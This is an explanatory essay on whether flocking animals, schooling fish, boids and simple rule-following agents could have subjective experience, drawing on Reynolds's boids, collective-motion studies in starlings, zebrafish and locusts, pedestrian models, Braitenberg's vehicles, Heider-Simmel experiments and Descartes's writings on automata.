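# Whether Flocking Birds, Schooling Fish and Simple Simulated Agents Could Have Subjective Experience

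## How simulated flocks work and what is meant by experience

A flock of starlings or a school of herring turns, splits and closes up again so smoothly that something seems to be directing it. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, a paper on computer animation, called this impression of "intentional, centralized control" perhaps the most puzzling thing about flocks, because all the evidence indicated that each animal acts only on what it perceives around it. Craig Reynolds, then a programmer at the computer company Symbolics, made simulated birds flock without central control by giving them three short rules. He called them boids, short for "bird-oid" objects, and used the same word for simulated fish.

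Edmund Selous, an English bird-watcher, kept notes on flocks for more than thirty years. Hayes (2011) recounts in *Flights of Fancy* that Selous thought the idea of appointed leaders ridiculous and concluded that the birds must be sharing thoughts directly. Hayes points out that even with telepathy, if each of N birds has to tell every other bird which way it prefers to go, the flock exchanges almost N² messages, and large flocks ought to take longer to decide. Yong (2013) attributes Selous's mistake to the common assumption that complicated behaviour must have an equally complicated basis.

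Boids undercut that assumption. If three rules are enough to produce flocking, does anything that flocks feel anything while it does so?

### Three rules and a neighbourhood

Reynolds listed the rules in order of precedence:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from nearby flockmates before hitting them.
2. Velocity matching: match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centering: stay close to nearby flockmates.

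All three rules are local, meaning they use only what an individual can detect about its near neighbours. A rule model is any mathematical or computer model that reproduces group movement from such rules.

Each boid responds only to neighbours within a sphere around it, and a neighbour's influence weakens with distance. Reynolds had first tried pulling every boid toward the centre of the whole flock, but this made the members of a widely scattered flock all converge on one point at once. Limiting the neighbourhood solved the problem. Flock centering hardly moves a boid deep inside the flock, because it has neighbours on every side, but it turns a boid at the edge inward, because all its neighbours lie to one side. Since a boid needs only a few others close by, the flock can also split around a pillar and keep going.

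That these rules hold a large group together is still surprising. Until seeing the boids run, Hayes expected the rules to produce small, scattered flocks, each about the size of one neighbourhood. But neighbourhoods overlap, so a turn at one end of the flock spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the other end.

The program repeats its calculation at least once per frame. For each boid, it measures the relative positions and velocities of the neighbours, calculates an acceleration from each rule, combines the results, and moves the boid a small distance along its new heading. On Reynolds's machine, a flock of 80 required 6,400 boid-to-boid comparisons and about 95 seconds of computing per frame, so ten seconds of film took about eight hours. Random numbers set the starting positions and speeds, but the rest of the simulation is deterministic, so the same start always produces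 the same flight.

### One step, worked through

A common simplified version multiplies each rule's result by a fixed weight and adds the products. In two dimensions, a single step can be written out in half a page.

A boid at (0, 0) has velocity (1, 0), so it is moving right. It has one neighbour at (2, 0) with velocity (0, 1) and another at (0, 2) with velocity (1, 1).

Collision avoidance, now usually called separation, reverses the offset to each neighbour and divides it by the squared distance. The neighbour on the right contributes −(2, 0)/4 = (−0.5, 0) and the neighbour above contributes −(0, 2)/4 = (0, −0.5), for a total of (−0.5, −0.5). Alignment, or velocity matching, subtracts the boid's velocity from its neighbours' average velocity, which gives (0.5, 1) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 1). Cohesion, or flock centering, subtracts the boid's position from its neighbours' average position, which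 gives (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1).

| Rule | Result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Alignment | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| Cohesion | (1, 1) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Total change | | | (−0.65, 0.1) |

The new velocity is (1, 0) + (−0.65, 0.1) = (0.35, 0.1). The boid slows from a speed of 1 to about 0.36 and turns slightly upward. The program does the same calculation for both neighbours, then starts the next frame from the new positions. The calculation contains no term for the flock, its shape or where it is going.

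Reynolds tried averaging of this sort in an early version. It worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight but badly in emergencies, because when two rules give opposite turns, they cancel out and the boid flies into the wall. So he ranked the rules by precedence. Each boid has a maximum acceleration, which the program allots to the rules in order until none is left. Suppose the maximum in the example is 0.5. Separation requires about 0.71, so it uses all of the available acceleration and the other two rules have no effect. The new velocity is about (0.65, −0.35). With the same neighbours and the same rules, the boid now swerves downward, whereas the weighted sum had it drifting up.

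### What Reynolds left out

Reynolds set out to simulate only the part of a bird's behaviour that lets it take part in a flock. He compared boids with the particles that animators use for smoke and fire. He guessed that a boid's behaviour might be ten or a hundred times more complex than a particle's, and said that both are far simpler than a real bird's.

The program already holds the exact position and velocity of every object in the scene, so a boid does not need vision. Reynolds had to discard information until the boid had roughly what a real animal would have after perceiving its surroundings. He called the method "quite ad hoc" and noted that simple maze-like shapes would confuse a boid, while a boid with real vision would get through them easily.

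Reynolds also wrote that boids have "no significant mental state". In context, he was referring to what the program tracks, which includes a boid's position and motion but not hunger, fear of predators or the need for sleep. Other programmers had already built simulated creatures with such motives. Adding a number labelled "hunger" would make a boid's behaviour richer, but Reynolds did not discuss whether it would make the boid hungry.

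The paper still often describes boids in mental terms. Boids have "urges", a "brain" and a "boid's eye view", and Reynolds joked that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". The "boid's eye view" is a coordinate system with the boid at its origin. In the worked step above, it amounts to subtracting one position from another.

### What experience means

Definitions of experience usually start from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel holds that a creature is conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism". It has to be like something "for the organism", not just for an observer. He explains in a footnote that the phrase refers to how it is for the subject, not to resemblance. Experience is this felt side of a state, which philosophers also call subjective experience or phenomenal consciousness.

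*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* takes Nagel's phrase as its baseline definition and adds that feeling, in this sense, need not involve emotion. A faint impression of brightness would count, provided there is someone who has it. A creature also does not need to reflect on itself to have experiences. Nagel thought that animals without language or thought have experiences but no beliefs about them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which deals with consciousness in AI systems, also distinguishes experience from self-consciousness and from a system's access to its own information for report and control.

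In flocking, as elsewhere, having experiences is different from being able to detect, react and steer. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "awareness" to mean information that is directly available for controlling behaviour. He counts explaining awareness among the "easy" problems, and calls explaining experience the "hard" one. A boid detects its neighbours in at least a thin sense, since their positions change its course. Whether there is something it is like to be the boid is a separate question. Nagel thought no analysis of what a system does could settle it, because the same analysis could apply to robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. He allowed that such robots might be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences, but he thought nobody could find this out just by analysing the concept of experience.

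People with blindsight seem to show that steering can occur without experience. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on the subject, describes how such people, when made to guess, can indicate where an object is and whether it is moving, and how one walked around obstacles in a room without help. That is close to what a boid does. However, researchers dispute whether people with blindsight see nothing at all. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied one patient, GR. They reproduced the usual results in two experiments, but in a third, GR's performance looked more like severely degraded conscious vision than unconscious vision. If they are right about GR and the finding holds for others, blindsight is not an example of steering with no experience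 at all. Steering and experience would still be distinct ideas, and showing that GR saw anything would still take evidence beyond the steering.

Nagel took it as settled that bats, mice, pigeons and whales have experience. He chose a bat over a wasp or a flounder because people "gradually shed their faith" that animals have experience as they move further from mammals. By his examples, a flocking bird is a clear case and a fish is a doubtful one. But he was describing what people believe, and he offered no test for experience. In the same paper he says it is very difficult to say in general what provides evidence of it.

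One of Nagel's warnings applies directly to fish. We cannot imagine what sonar is like for a bat, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is like nothing. Intelligent Martians who could not imagine our experience would likewise be wrong to deny that we have any. A schooling fish senses pressure waves in the water with an organ called the lateral line, and our inability to imagine that sense does not show that it is like nothing for the fish.

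### Boid, animal and group

"Does a flock feel?" runs together questions about three different things.

A boid, the simulated individual, consists of stored numbers and the procedures that update them. In 1987 a single machine updated all 80 boids, so none had its own hardware. Reynolds considered giving each boid its own processor to save time. Robots that follow local rules are closer to animals in this respect, since each has its own body.

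A living starling or herring has a nervous system and a history, and it does much besides flock or school. Any rules that describe how it moves in a group describe only a small part of its life.

The group, or "group subject", is the flock or school as a whole, considered as something that might have experiences of its own, in addition to any its members have. The idea is old. Reynolds quotes an anonymous seventeenth-century writer who saw thousands of fishes move "as a huge beast", and Hayes describes starlings over a riverbank moving as if the flock were a single organism.

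Nagel's phrase "for the organism" helps to distinguish individual animals, groups and simulated agents as candidates for experience. If each starling in a flock of a thousand has experience, there are a thousand points of view, but it doesn't follow that the flock has one of its own. The shape that delights a watcher on the ground also need not appear in any bird's experience. In a 1998 interview that clairelevans quotes in *The Hidden Bird Algorithm*, Reynolds compared belonging to a flock with driving in traffic, and watching a flock with standing at the roadside. An answer for one of the three candidates therefore doesn't carry over to the others, and someone could consistently hold that herring feel but that neither schools nor boids do.

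### Two tempting inferences

People draw opposite conclusions from the success of boids, and both conclusions come easily.

One argument is that simple rules produce the behaviour, so nothing is felt. Why Evolution Is True's *Are insects sentient?* (2023) raises the same worry about insects, which might be "merely chitinous robots" (chitin is the material of their shells) that evolution has programmed to act as if they had feelings. The argument is partly right. Flocking alone is not a sign of feeling, because the rules can explain it without any reference to feeling.

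Concluding from this that nothing is felt requires a further premise. For a starling, the premise is that nothing goes on in the bird beyond what the rules describe, and Reynolds said the opposite. For a boid, the rules are the whole program, so the inference looks much stronger. But it still assumes that any experience would show up in a description of the mechanism. Nagel gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that an objective physical description leaves out the subject's point of view, even when it describes a human brain. If we concluded that a boid feels nothing because no line of its code represents feeling, we would have to conclude by the same reasoning that humans feel nothing.

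The opposite inference is that whatever moves as if alive feels something. This inference is weak because it takes very little to make something look alive. Parovel's *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023) reviews decades of experiments with plain geometric shapes. In the best-known one, by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched two triangles and a disk move around a rectangle and described them as aggressive, shy or brave. In another, a square darted off just before a second square reached it, and viewers said that it ran away "because afraid". The cues can be quite exact. When one shape chases another among distractors, viewers stop noticing the chase once the pursuer's heading strays more than about 30 degrees from its target. Parovel describes the impression of life as fast and automatic, and says it persists even when viewers know they are looking at shapes on a screen. Readily seeing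 life in motion would have helped our ancestors spot predators and prey. In a forest the impression is presumably right much of the time, but it is no evidence that a square on a screen is afraid.

Reynolds admitted that the validity of his boids simulations was difficult to measure objectively. They showed some agreement with published statistics on real flocks and schools, but he gave more weight to the fact that many viewers immediately recognised a flock, even though the boids were rigid little shapes like paper airplanes, with no flapping wings or turning heads.

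The impression a robot swarm makes depends on more than the rules it follows. For *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) staged public performances with three swarms, made up of small tabletop robots, flying robots and human-sized robots, and collected questionnaires from 54 spectators. The swarms shared several behaviours, run from the same code. Spectators compared the tabletop robots to ants, cells and schools of fish, and saw mutual assistance and community in them. Some saw curiosity or vulnerability in the flying robots, while others saw a threat. The human-sized robots reminded people of dancers and swans, but also of military figures. The odds of a higher sympathy rating were about six times as great for the tabletop robots as for the human-sized ones, and the odds of a higher hostility rating were about a tenth as great.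 The swarms also differed in movement, sound and staging, so Imran and colleagues could not say which difference produced which reaction.

The inference has a second gap when it is applied to the whole flock. A flock looks like one huge animal because its members move together, but boids do this without a central controller, and no boid perceives the whole flock. Coordinated movement is therefore not enough to show that the flock has a point of view of its own, which it would need in order to be a subject.

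## What simple-rule models show about real fish, birds and locusts

Reynolds wrote his rules to make convincing animation, whether or not real birds followed them. Biologists and physicists have since measured how real animals respond to their neighbours, at first from photographs of wild flocks and more recently by putting animals into virtual reality with simulated companions. Some of the early guesses have held up badly, but a few lines of mathematics describe quite closely how several species move when they follow one another. If a starling or a zebrafish followed such rules exactly, would that be a reason to think it feels nothing?

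### Particles that copy their neighbours

The best-known rule model in physics is even simpler than Reynolds's. In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995) simulated particles that all move at the same constant speed and follow a single rule. At each step, every particle takes on the average direction of all the particles within a fixed radius, itself included, plus a random error called noise. Nothing draws the particles together or keeps them apart.

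If a particle is heading due east and its two neighbours are heading due north, averaging the three directions as arrows of equal length gives an arrow pointing one-third of a unit east and two-thirds of a unit north, or about 63 degrees north of east. If the noise can shift the result by up to 6 degrees either way, the new heading lies between about 57 and 69 degrees north of east.

When noise is high and the particles are sparse, they move more or less at random. As the noise falls or the density rises, they begin to align, until nearly all of them travel in one direction, which the program does not specify. Vicsek and colleagues compared this to a magnet, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up and heat disturbs them. Applied to animals, the model implies that crowding alone can get a disorderly group moving in the same direction.

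From the beginning, Vicsek and colleagues suggested applying the same model to fish schools, herds, bird flocks and bacterial colonies, and to experiments with disks floating on an air table.

### Starlings and their nearest neighbours

In the winter of 2005–06, physicists in Rome photographed starlings gathering at dusk over their roost by the main railway station. In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007) used pairs of these photographs, taken ten times a second, to reconstruct each bird's position in three dimensions. They analysed ten flocking events, with up to 2,600 birds in a flock, whereas earlier studies had covered a few dozen animals.

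Ballerini and colleagues inferred which neighbours a starling was responding to from the birds' positions. A starling's nearest neighbour was seldom directly ahead of it or behind it. If the birds ignored each other, the nearest neighbour would be equally likely to lie in any direction, so this pattern was evidence of interaction. The pattern weakened for the second-nearest neighbour, the third-nearest and so on, and on average it disappeared after the sixth or seventh.

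The flocks varied enough in density to test an assumption in both Reynolds's program and the Vicsek model, that an individual responds to whatever lies within a certain distance. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.68 metres in the densest flock and 1.51 metres in the sparsest. A starling that responded to every bird within a fixed distance would respond to about ten birds in the densest flock and only one in the sparsest. In fact, the number of neighbours a starling responded to did not vary significantly with density, and starlings in sparser flocks responded to birds farther away.

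Responding to a fixed number of neighbours seems to help birds survive a falcon attack. Ballerini and colleagues simulated an attack on two kinds of flock that differed only in how individuals picked their neighbours. Flocks most often stayed whole when each bird responded to a fixed number of neighbours. When birds instead responded to neighbours within a fixed distance, the flock most often broke into five pieces, because a bird that strayed out of range lost contact with the rest.

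A starling has an unobstructed view of more than the six or seven neighbours it responds to, so Ballerini and colleagues concluded that the limit comes from how its brain processes what it sees. They linked it to the ability to keep track of a few objects at once without counting them. Trained pigeons can tell sets of objects apart by number if the sets have fewer than seven members. The link is an inference from the similarity between these numbers, and they also suggested that six or seven may simply be the best compromise between getting information from too few neighbours and averaging over too many badly informed ones.

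If the tracking explanation is right, a flocking starling does something perceptually demanding that a boid doesn't. But the simulated birds in the attack experiment followed the same measured rule, keeping to a fixed number of neighbours, without any perception. A program can do this by sorting stored distances and stopping at the seventh entry, whereas a bird needs to be able to track objects.

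### An equation for a following fish

Researchers have found a much more exact rule in zebrafish. In *Reverse engineering the control law for schooling in zebrafish using virtual reality*, Li, Nagy and colleagues (2025) put juvenile fish about a centimetre long, one at a time, into a bowl of water 34 centimetres across. Cameras tracked the real fish while a projector drew a virtual fish on the wall of the bowl, constantly redrawing it so that it looked solid from the real fish's position. The experimenters decided how the virtual fish swam, so any relation between their movements had to come from the real fish.

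The real fish followed at a fairly steady distance, which increased with the leader's speed. Li and colleagues described this with a formula they call BioPD. The letters PD stand for "proportional-derivative", an engineering term for a controller that responds both to the size of an error and to how fast the error is changing. For forward movement the formula is

v = −(Kp·y + Kd·ẏ) × exp(−y² / 2r²)

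Here v is the follower's forward speed, y is its position minus the leader's, which is negative when the follower is behind, and ẏ is the rate at which y changes. The gains Kp = 2.3 and Kd = 0.58 set how strongly the fish responds to the gap and to changes in it. The last factor, with r = 0.07 metres, weakens the response to distant fish. A matching formula gives the sideways speed.

If a follower is 0.05 metres behind and the gap is not changing, then y = −0.05 and ẏ = 0. The bracket is 2.3 × (−0.05) = −0.115, which the minus sign in front makes positive. The last factor is exp(−0.0025/0.0098), or about 0.775. The fish therefore swims forward at 0.115 × 0.775, or about 0.089 metres per second, which is nearly nine body lengths per second. The speed peaks at about 0.098 metres per second when the follower is 0.07 metres behind. At 0.21 metres it is only about 0.005, so the follower has almost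 stopped following.

Li and colleagues then looked for conditions in which the formula failed. Young zebrafish swim in bursts, with a flick of the tail and then a glide, but the followers responded in the same way to a virtual leader that moved smoothly. They also kept following when the leader vanished briefly and reappeared where it would have been had it stayed visible. When the leader moved in jumps, the fish followed less well only if it made fewer than about five jumps a second. Li and colleagues inferred that the fish combine information over roughly a fifth of a second, and suggested that this may involve working memory for places.

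In the test most relevant to minds, Li and colleagues linked two bowls so that each of two real fish saw a projection of the other. Whenever one fish took the lead, the computer could take over the image of the follower and move it by the formula. They call this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people conversing with it can tell it from a human. Here the leading fish served as the judge, and its response was measured by how it swam. The pair interacted in much the same way when the formula was in control. The difference between real fish and the model was 0.08 for forward speed and 0.0 for turning speed, on a measure where zero means the two distributions are identical.

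Passing this test is a real but narrow achievement. The follower only had to follow, and the leader could not ask it anything. Li and colleagues deliberately left leading out of the formula because other processes drive it, such as indifference to companions or a goal elsewhere. BioPD therefore does not describe a fish that swims off towards food.

Li and colleagues also put the formula into small cars, flying drones and a boat, each of which had to chase a virtual leader along a wavy path. They used the gains they had measured in zebrafish and scaled the parameters only for the size of the machine. The formula did almost as well as a standard controller that engineers had tuned to each machine. They think it transfers so easily because it deals only with positions and speeds, and leaves out the forces that move a particular body. That would also explain why it fits zebrafish and boats equally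 well without describing what goes on inside either of them.

### Locusts between two swarms

Young desert locusts, which can't fly, march across the ground in enormous bands. For years they were a favourite example of the Vicsek model, because laboratory experiments seemed to show that they began marching in the same direction once there were enough of them. But dense groups also tend to be orderly, so an observer who sees a locust align with a dense, orderly crowd can't tell whether it is responding to the density or the order.

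Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, first studied wild bands in Kenya. They caught locusts, disabled one of their senses, and put them back. Whether the locusts marched with the band depended on seeing their neighbours. Those with clipped antennae still marched with it, but those with painted-over eyes kept moving in random directions, even when others bumped into them.

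In the laboratory, Sayin and colleagues surrounded single locusts with a virtual swarm and varied its density (1 to 64 locusts per square metre) and order (random to identical headings) separately. The real locusts aligned with the swarm when it was orderly, even if it contained only a few virtual locusts, and density made no significant difference. Sayin and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier laboratory data, allowing for the statistical effects of group size, and the apparent effect of density disappeared there too.

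Sayin and colleagues tested whether locusts copy their neighbours' direction at all by putting a locust midway between two virtual bands marching side by side in the same direction. In a model with both attraction and alignment, the pulls to left and right cancel, so the locust moves in the same direction as the bands. The real locusts mostly turned and headed straight for one band or the other.

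To explain this, Sayin and colleagues used a ring attractor, a network of simulated nerve cells that each stand for a direction, like the points of a compass. Seeing a neighbour produces a "bump" of activity in the cells for that neighbour's bearing. Cells for similar directions excite each other, while cells for very different directions inhibit each other. If two neighbours lie at similar bearings, their bumps merge and the animal heads between them. If the bearings are far apart, one bump suppresses the other and the animal heads towards one neighbour. The locust in the middle had a band on each side, so in this model it would head towards one of them.

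The network represents where the neighbours are but not which way they are going. Locusts still end up marching together because each is drawn to others moving away in front of it, and following them soon takes it in their direction. *An Alignment-Free Explanation for Collective Predator Evasion in Moving Animal Groups* (2025), a simulation study by other researchers, similarly reports that attraction and repulsion alone can reproduce the way a group evades a predator, which people had thought required an alignment rule. Perfectly coordinated movement is therefore poor evidence that the members of a flock are matching headings.

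In a Max Planck Society statement, *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* (2025), Iain Couzin, the senior scientist on the locust study, said that "we need to model them as cognitive agents", which process their surroundings and decide where to go. "Cognitive" here means that the animal holds an internal representation of its neighbours and that the parts of this representation compete. Sayin and colleagues ran the proposed mechanism, a ring attractor, in 100 simulated agents placed between two sets of targets, and these agents also turned towards one set or the other. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) likewise puts a ring attractor inside each of its simulated animals. Replacing a particle with a small neural network brings the model closer to the locust's nervous system, but it does not help settle whether locusts feel anything.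 The resemblance is also partly a hypothesis, because nobody has yet found the circuits that real locusts use to pursue their neighbours.

Li and colleagues had given the zebrafish a similar choice by showing them two virtual leaders swimming side by side. The follower swam between the leaders when they were close together, but switched to following one when they were far enough apart. BioPD reproduced the switch once it accounted for perspective in the fish's eye. A short formula with no nerve cells and a simulated ring of nerve cells therefore both produce the same sudden change from compromise to choice, so seeing an animal make that change doesn't show which mechanism, if either, it uses.

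### People in corridors

People disagree about whether fish have experiences, so it is hard to judge from fish whether an animal whose behavior fits a simple-rule model could have them. This is easier to judge in a species whose members certainly have experiences.

*How simple rules determine pedestrian behavior and crowd disasters* (Moussaïd, Helbing and Theraulaz, 2011) models walking people with two rules of thumb. A pedestrian looks in each possible direction, estimates how far they could walk before hitting something, and picks the direction that would take them closest to their destination. They then walk at a comfortable speed, slowing if necessary to stay at least half a second away from the first obstacle in that direction.

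Under the first rule, the model pedestrian takes the direction that leaves the shortest distance to the destination. If a is the angle between a possible direction and the destination, f is the free distance in that direction and D is how far ahead the pedestrian looks, then the square of the remaining distance is D² + f² − 2Df·cos(a). Suppose D is 10 metres and somebody is standing 3 metres straight ahead. Walking straight on would leave 7 metres to go, while a path at 30 degrees that is clear for 10 metres would leave about 5.2, so the pedestrian veers off. The second rule limits speed to the distance to the obstacle divided by 0.5 seconds, so a pedestrian 0.4 metres from an obstacle can walk at no more than 0.8 metres per second.

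Moussaïd and colleagues tested the model against the movements of 40 volunteers who passed each other, or stepped around someone standing still, in a corridor in Bordeaux. The predicted paths closely matched the real ones. In simulated streets, people walking in opposite directions formed lanes, as real crowds do. At higher densities, stop-and-go waves travelled backwards through the crowd at about 0.6 metres per second.

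The simulation of a crush included the physical forces between bodies pressed together. The simulated people could then no longer control their movements, and sudden releases of pressure threw groups of them in all directions. The sizes of these movements closely matched those a surveillance camera recorded during a real crowd disaster.

The people in that recording were presumably terrified. The model reproduces their movement from body sizes, positions, speeds and contact forces, with no variable for terror. The volunteers in Bordeaux may have been bored, amused or slightly embarrassed at nearly colliding with a stranger, and the model leaves that out too. A good fit from simple rules is therefore no reason to deny that an animal has experiences, because simple rules also fit the movement of people, who do have them.

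We know that pedestrians feel things because we are pedestrians ourselves and because other people tell us how they feel. We don't learn it from models of how they walk. Starlings can't tell us how they feel, but the evidence about them also has to come from something other than a movement model, such as studies of perception or of how animals deal with injury. Those studies may support or count against the idea that birds feel things, and a flocking model can't replace them, however well it fits.

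### Feelings supplied by the observer

Although rules can't show that feeling is absent, the look of a movement can easily mislead us into thinking that feeling is present. The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg showed this in the opening chapters of his book *Vehicles* (1984), using imaginary carts with a few sensors wired to their motors. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex describe the early ones.

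Braitenberg describes a cart with a light sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, and more light makes that motor run faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the left motor more, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down once it reaches the dark. Braitenberg expects the reader to call this cart a coward. Crossing the wires makes the same lamp speed up the right motor more, so the cart turns left and hits the lamp at speed. He calls this cart "AGGRESSIVE, obviously." If the wires are uncrossed again but light slows the motors, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, and Braitenberg says that it loves the lamp.

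Braitenberg writes of his carts that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves." Anyone who has followed the wiring knows why each cart moves as it does, although one with four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, seems to have values and even knowledge.

Braitenberg also thought it much harder to work out a mechanism from behaviour than to build one that produces the behaviour. *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Cosma Shalizi's review of the book, sums up this principle as "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". According to *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of Brown University course notes, Braitenberg holds that nobody can infer the mechanism from behaviour alone, because many different machines can behave in the same way. He hoped that building up such machines would make the problem of mind dissolve,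 but someone can accept his warning about inferring mechanisms without sharing that hope.

People can see moving shapes as alive even when the shapes have no wiring. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) asked 34 students to write down what happened in a film of two triangles, a disk and a rectangle. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described the shapes as living things, and two of them saw birds.

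Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the cardboard shapes in the film as people. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and thirty-three said that the disk went into the rectangle because it was afraid or wanted shelter. The experimenters showed a third group the film in reverse. All but two of these students still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. One student described the large triangle as a prisoner whom the disk had come to kill.

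The type of display can also affect how much feeling people see in the same moving shapes. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, showed a version of the film to one group on an ordinary screen and to another in a virtual-reality headset. Both groups watched it twice, the second time with instructions to imagine the shapes as human. On the second viewing, emotional terms rose from 23 to 40 per cent of the words about mental states in the headset group, but only from 28 to 31 per cent in the screen group.

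*HeartBees* (2020) uses a flock of boids to convey eight emotions by varying the strengths of the flocking rules, the top speed and the range of perception. Strong alignment keeps the flock together and gives an impression of trust or joy, while scattering suggests fear or disgust, and very fast motion expresses anger. Changing these settings is enough to make a joyful-looking flock look frightened. Starlings scattering from a falcon also look frightened, and they may well be, but the scattering alone can't show that they are.

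### How much a good fit can tell us

A rule's good fit should lower our confidence that zebrafish feel anything only if such a fit is more likely for a fish without feelings than for one with them, and raise it only if the reverse is true. To update the odds that the fish feels, we multiply them by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks a formula like BioPD has an 80 per cent chance of fitting a fish that feels and a 90 per cent chance of fitting one that doesn't. Learning that it fits lowers the probability that the fish feels from 50 per cent to about 47. Since such rules fit walking people and also steer boats, it is hard to see why the two likelihoods should differ even by that much.

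The same rule can also produce different movements. When Imran and colleagues ran the same code on their three robot swarms, a behaviour in which each robot chases another produced circles on all of them, but the circles differed in size and speed. The tabletop robots took 8 seconds to go round a circle with a radius of about 11 centimetres, while the flying robots took about 100 seconds to go round one with a radius of about 1.5 metres. In another behaviour, in which the robots repeatedly spread out and came back together, much of the difference in timing arose because one swarm's controllers updated 21 times a second and another's about 6 times. Movement depends on the body and how often its controller updates as well as on the rule, so even a correct rule for starlings would leave out much of what makes a starling fly as it does.

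If a formula explains how fish follow each other, we could drop the assumption that they feel for the sake of simplicity, but only if their following were our sole reason for making it. People who think fish feel pain usually point to other things fish do, which BioPD does not cover. The same reasoning would also have us drop the assumption that the volunteers in the Bordeaux corridor had feelings, since the model of their walking works without including any.

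The models do undermine Selous's kind of argument for minds, which infers some feeling or understanding from the beauty of a turning flock. Particles, boids and small boats can move in much the same way. The failure of this argument does not make a starling any less likely to feel.

The models also don't explain how an animal perceives where its neighbors are. BioPD starts with the leader's position, just as Reynolds's program starts with the stored position of every boid. A zebrafish has to work out that position from the light reaching its eyes, while the scene shifts and the leader slips in and out of view, and Li and colleagues say it is still unclear how it does this. If there is something it is like for a young zebrafish to see another fish ahead of it, that seeing happens in a step BioPD leaves out.

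## Whether an automaton can feel, from Descartes to Huxley and James

In a letter of 1646, the French philosopher René Descartes wrote that cranes flying in an orderly pattern act like clocks. He thought the same of honeybees, and of swallows when they arrive in spring. People reason about boids in much the same way, arguing that if a mechanism could produce the behavior, there is no reason to suppose that a mind is involved.

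An automaton is something whose movements all result from its physical mechanism and present stimuli. Descartes thought that animals were automata. More than two centuries later, the English biologist Thomas Huxley agreed, but thought that animals could feel and that humans were automata too. The American psychologist William James objected that feeling would then be useless, which it doesn't seem to be. These three writers had already made most of the arguments people now use for and against the idea that a bird or a fish is "only a machine".

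### Descartes's two tests

In part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes says that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. But he thinks we could always recognise a machine in human shape by two tests.

One test is language. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, or even cries out that it hurts when touched in a certain spot, but not one that arranges words to answer whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can.

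The other test is whether the machine can cope with any situation. It might do several things better than we do, but it would fail at others, because its parts need a particular arrangement for each action. Reason, by contrast, is a "universal instrument". Descartes thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to handle every situation in life.

Descartes thought that animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but don't show that they think what they say, while people born deaf invent their own signs. An animal that outdoes us at one task also does badly at many others, so he took its skill as no more a sign of mind than a clock's accuracy.

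Chatbots now hold the sort of conversation that Descartes thought no machine could, so his language test no longer separates people from machines. Neither of his tests ever showed whether something can feel, since a newborn baby fails both and few people conclude that it can't feel hungry.

### What Descartes denied to animals

In his letter about the cranes to the Marquess of Newcastle, translated in Jonathan Bennett's *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), Descartes makes the language test stricter. The words or signs must refer to something that comes up and must not merely express a passion. If a magpie has always been given a titbit for saying "hullo" to its mistress, its "hullo" expresses its wish to eat. The tricks that people teach dogs, horses and monkeys likewise express "their fear, their hope or their joy".

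Descartes compares animals to clocks in a letter that also, oddly, mentions fear, hope and joy. He explains that the bodily movements of a passion don't need thought. In humans thought accompanies these movements, but they often happen against our will, so they can't depend on thought. They might therefore happen in animals without any thought, perhaps even more violently than in us.

In February 1649 Descartes wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that nobody can prove that animals think, and that nobody can prove they don't, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". He could therefore only consider which was more probable. He found one argument for animal thought, which he called very obvious: animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, so they probably have sensation like ours, and our kind of sensation includes thought. He gave several arguments against it. He pointed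 out that in convulsions the human body moves without the mind's help and even in spite of it. He also argued that people can build automata that move without thought, so nature can presumably build better ones. He thought worms, flies and caterpillars were more likely to be machines than to have immortal souls. He gave the most weight to the argument that no animal has ever used real speech.

The argument about souls depends on a premise few scientists would now accept, that anything that thinks as we do must be immortal. It also depends on treating all animals alike. Descartes told Newcastle that there is no reason to believe that some animals think without believing that all do, and that oysters and sponges are too imperfect for this to be credible. But someone who thinks experience depends on a certain kind of nervous system can believe that a starling has it and that a sponge, which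 has no nervous system, does not.

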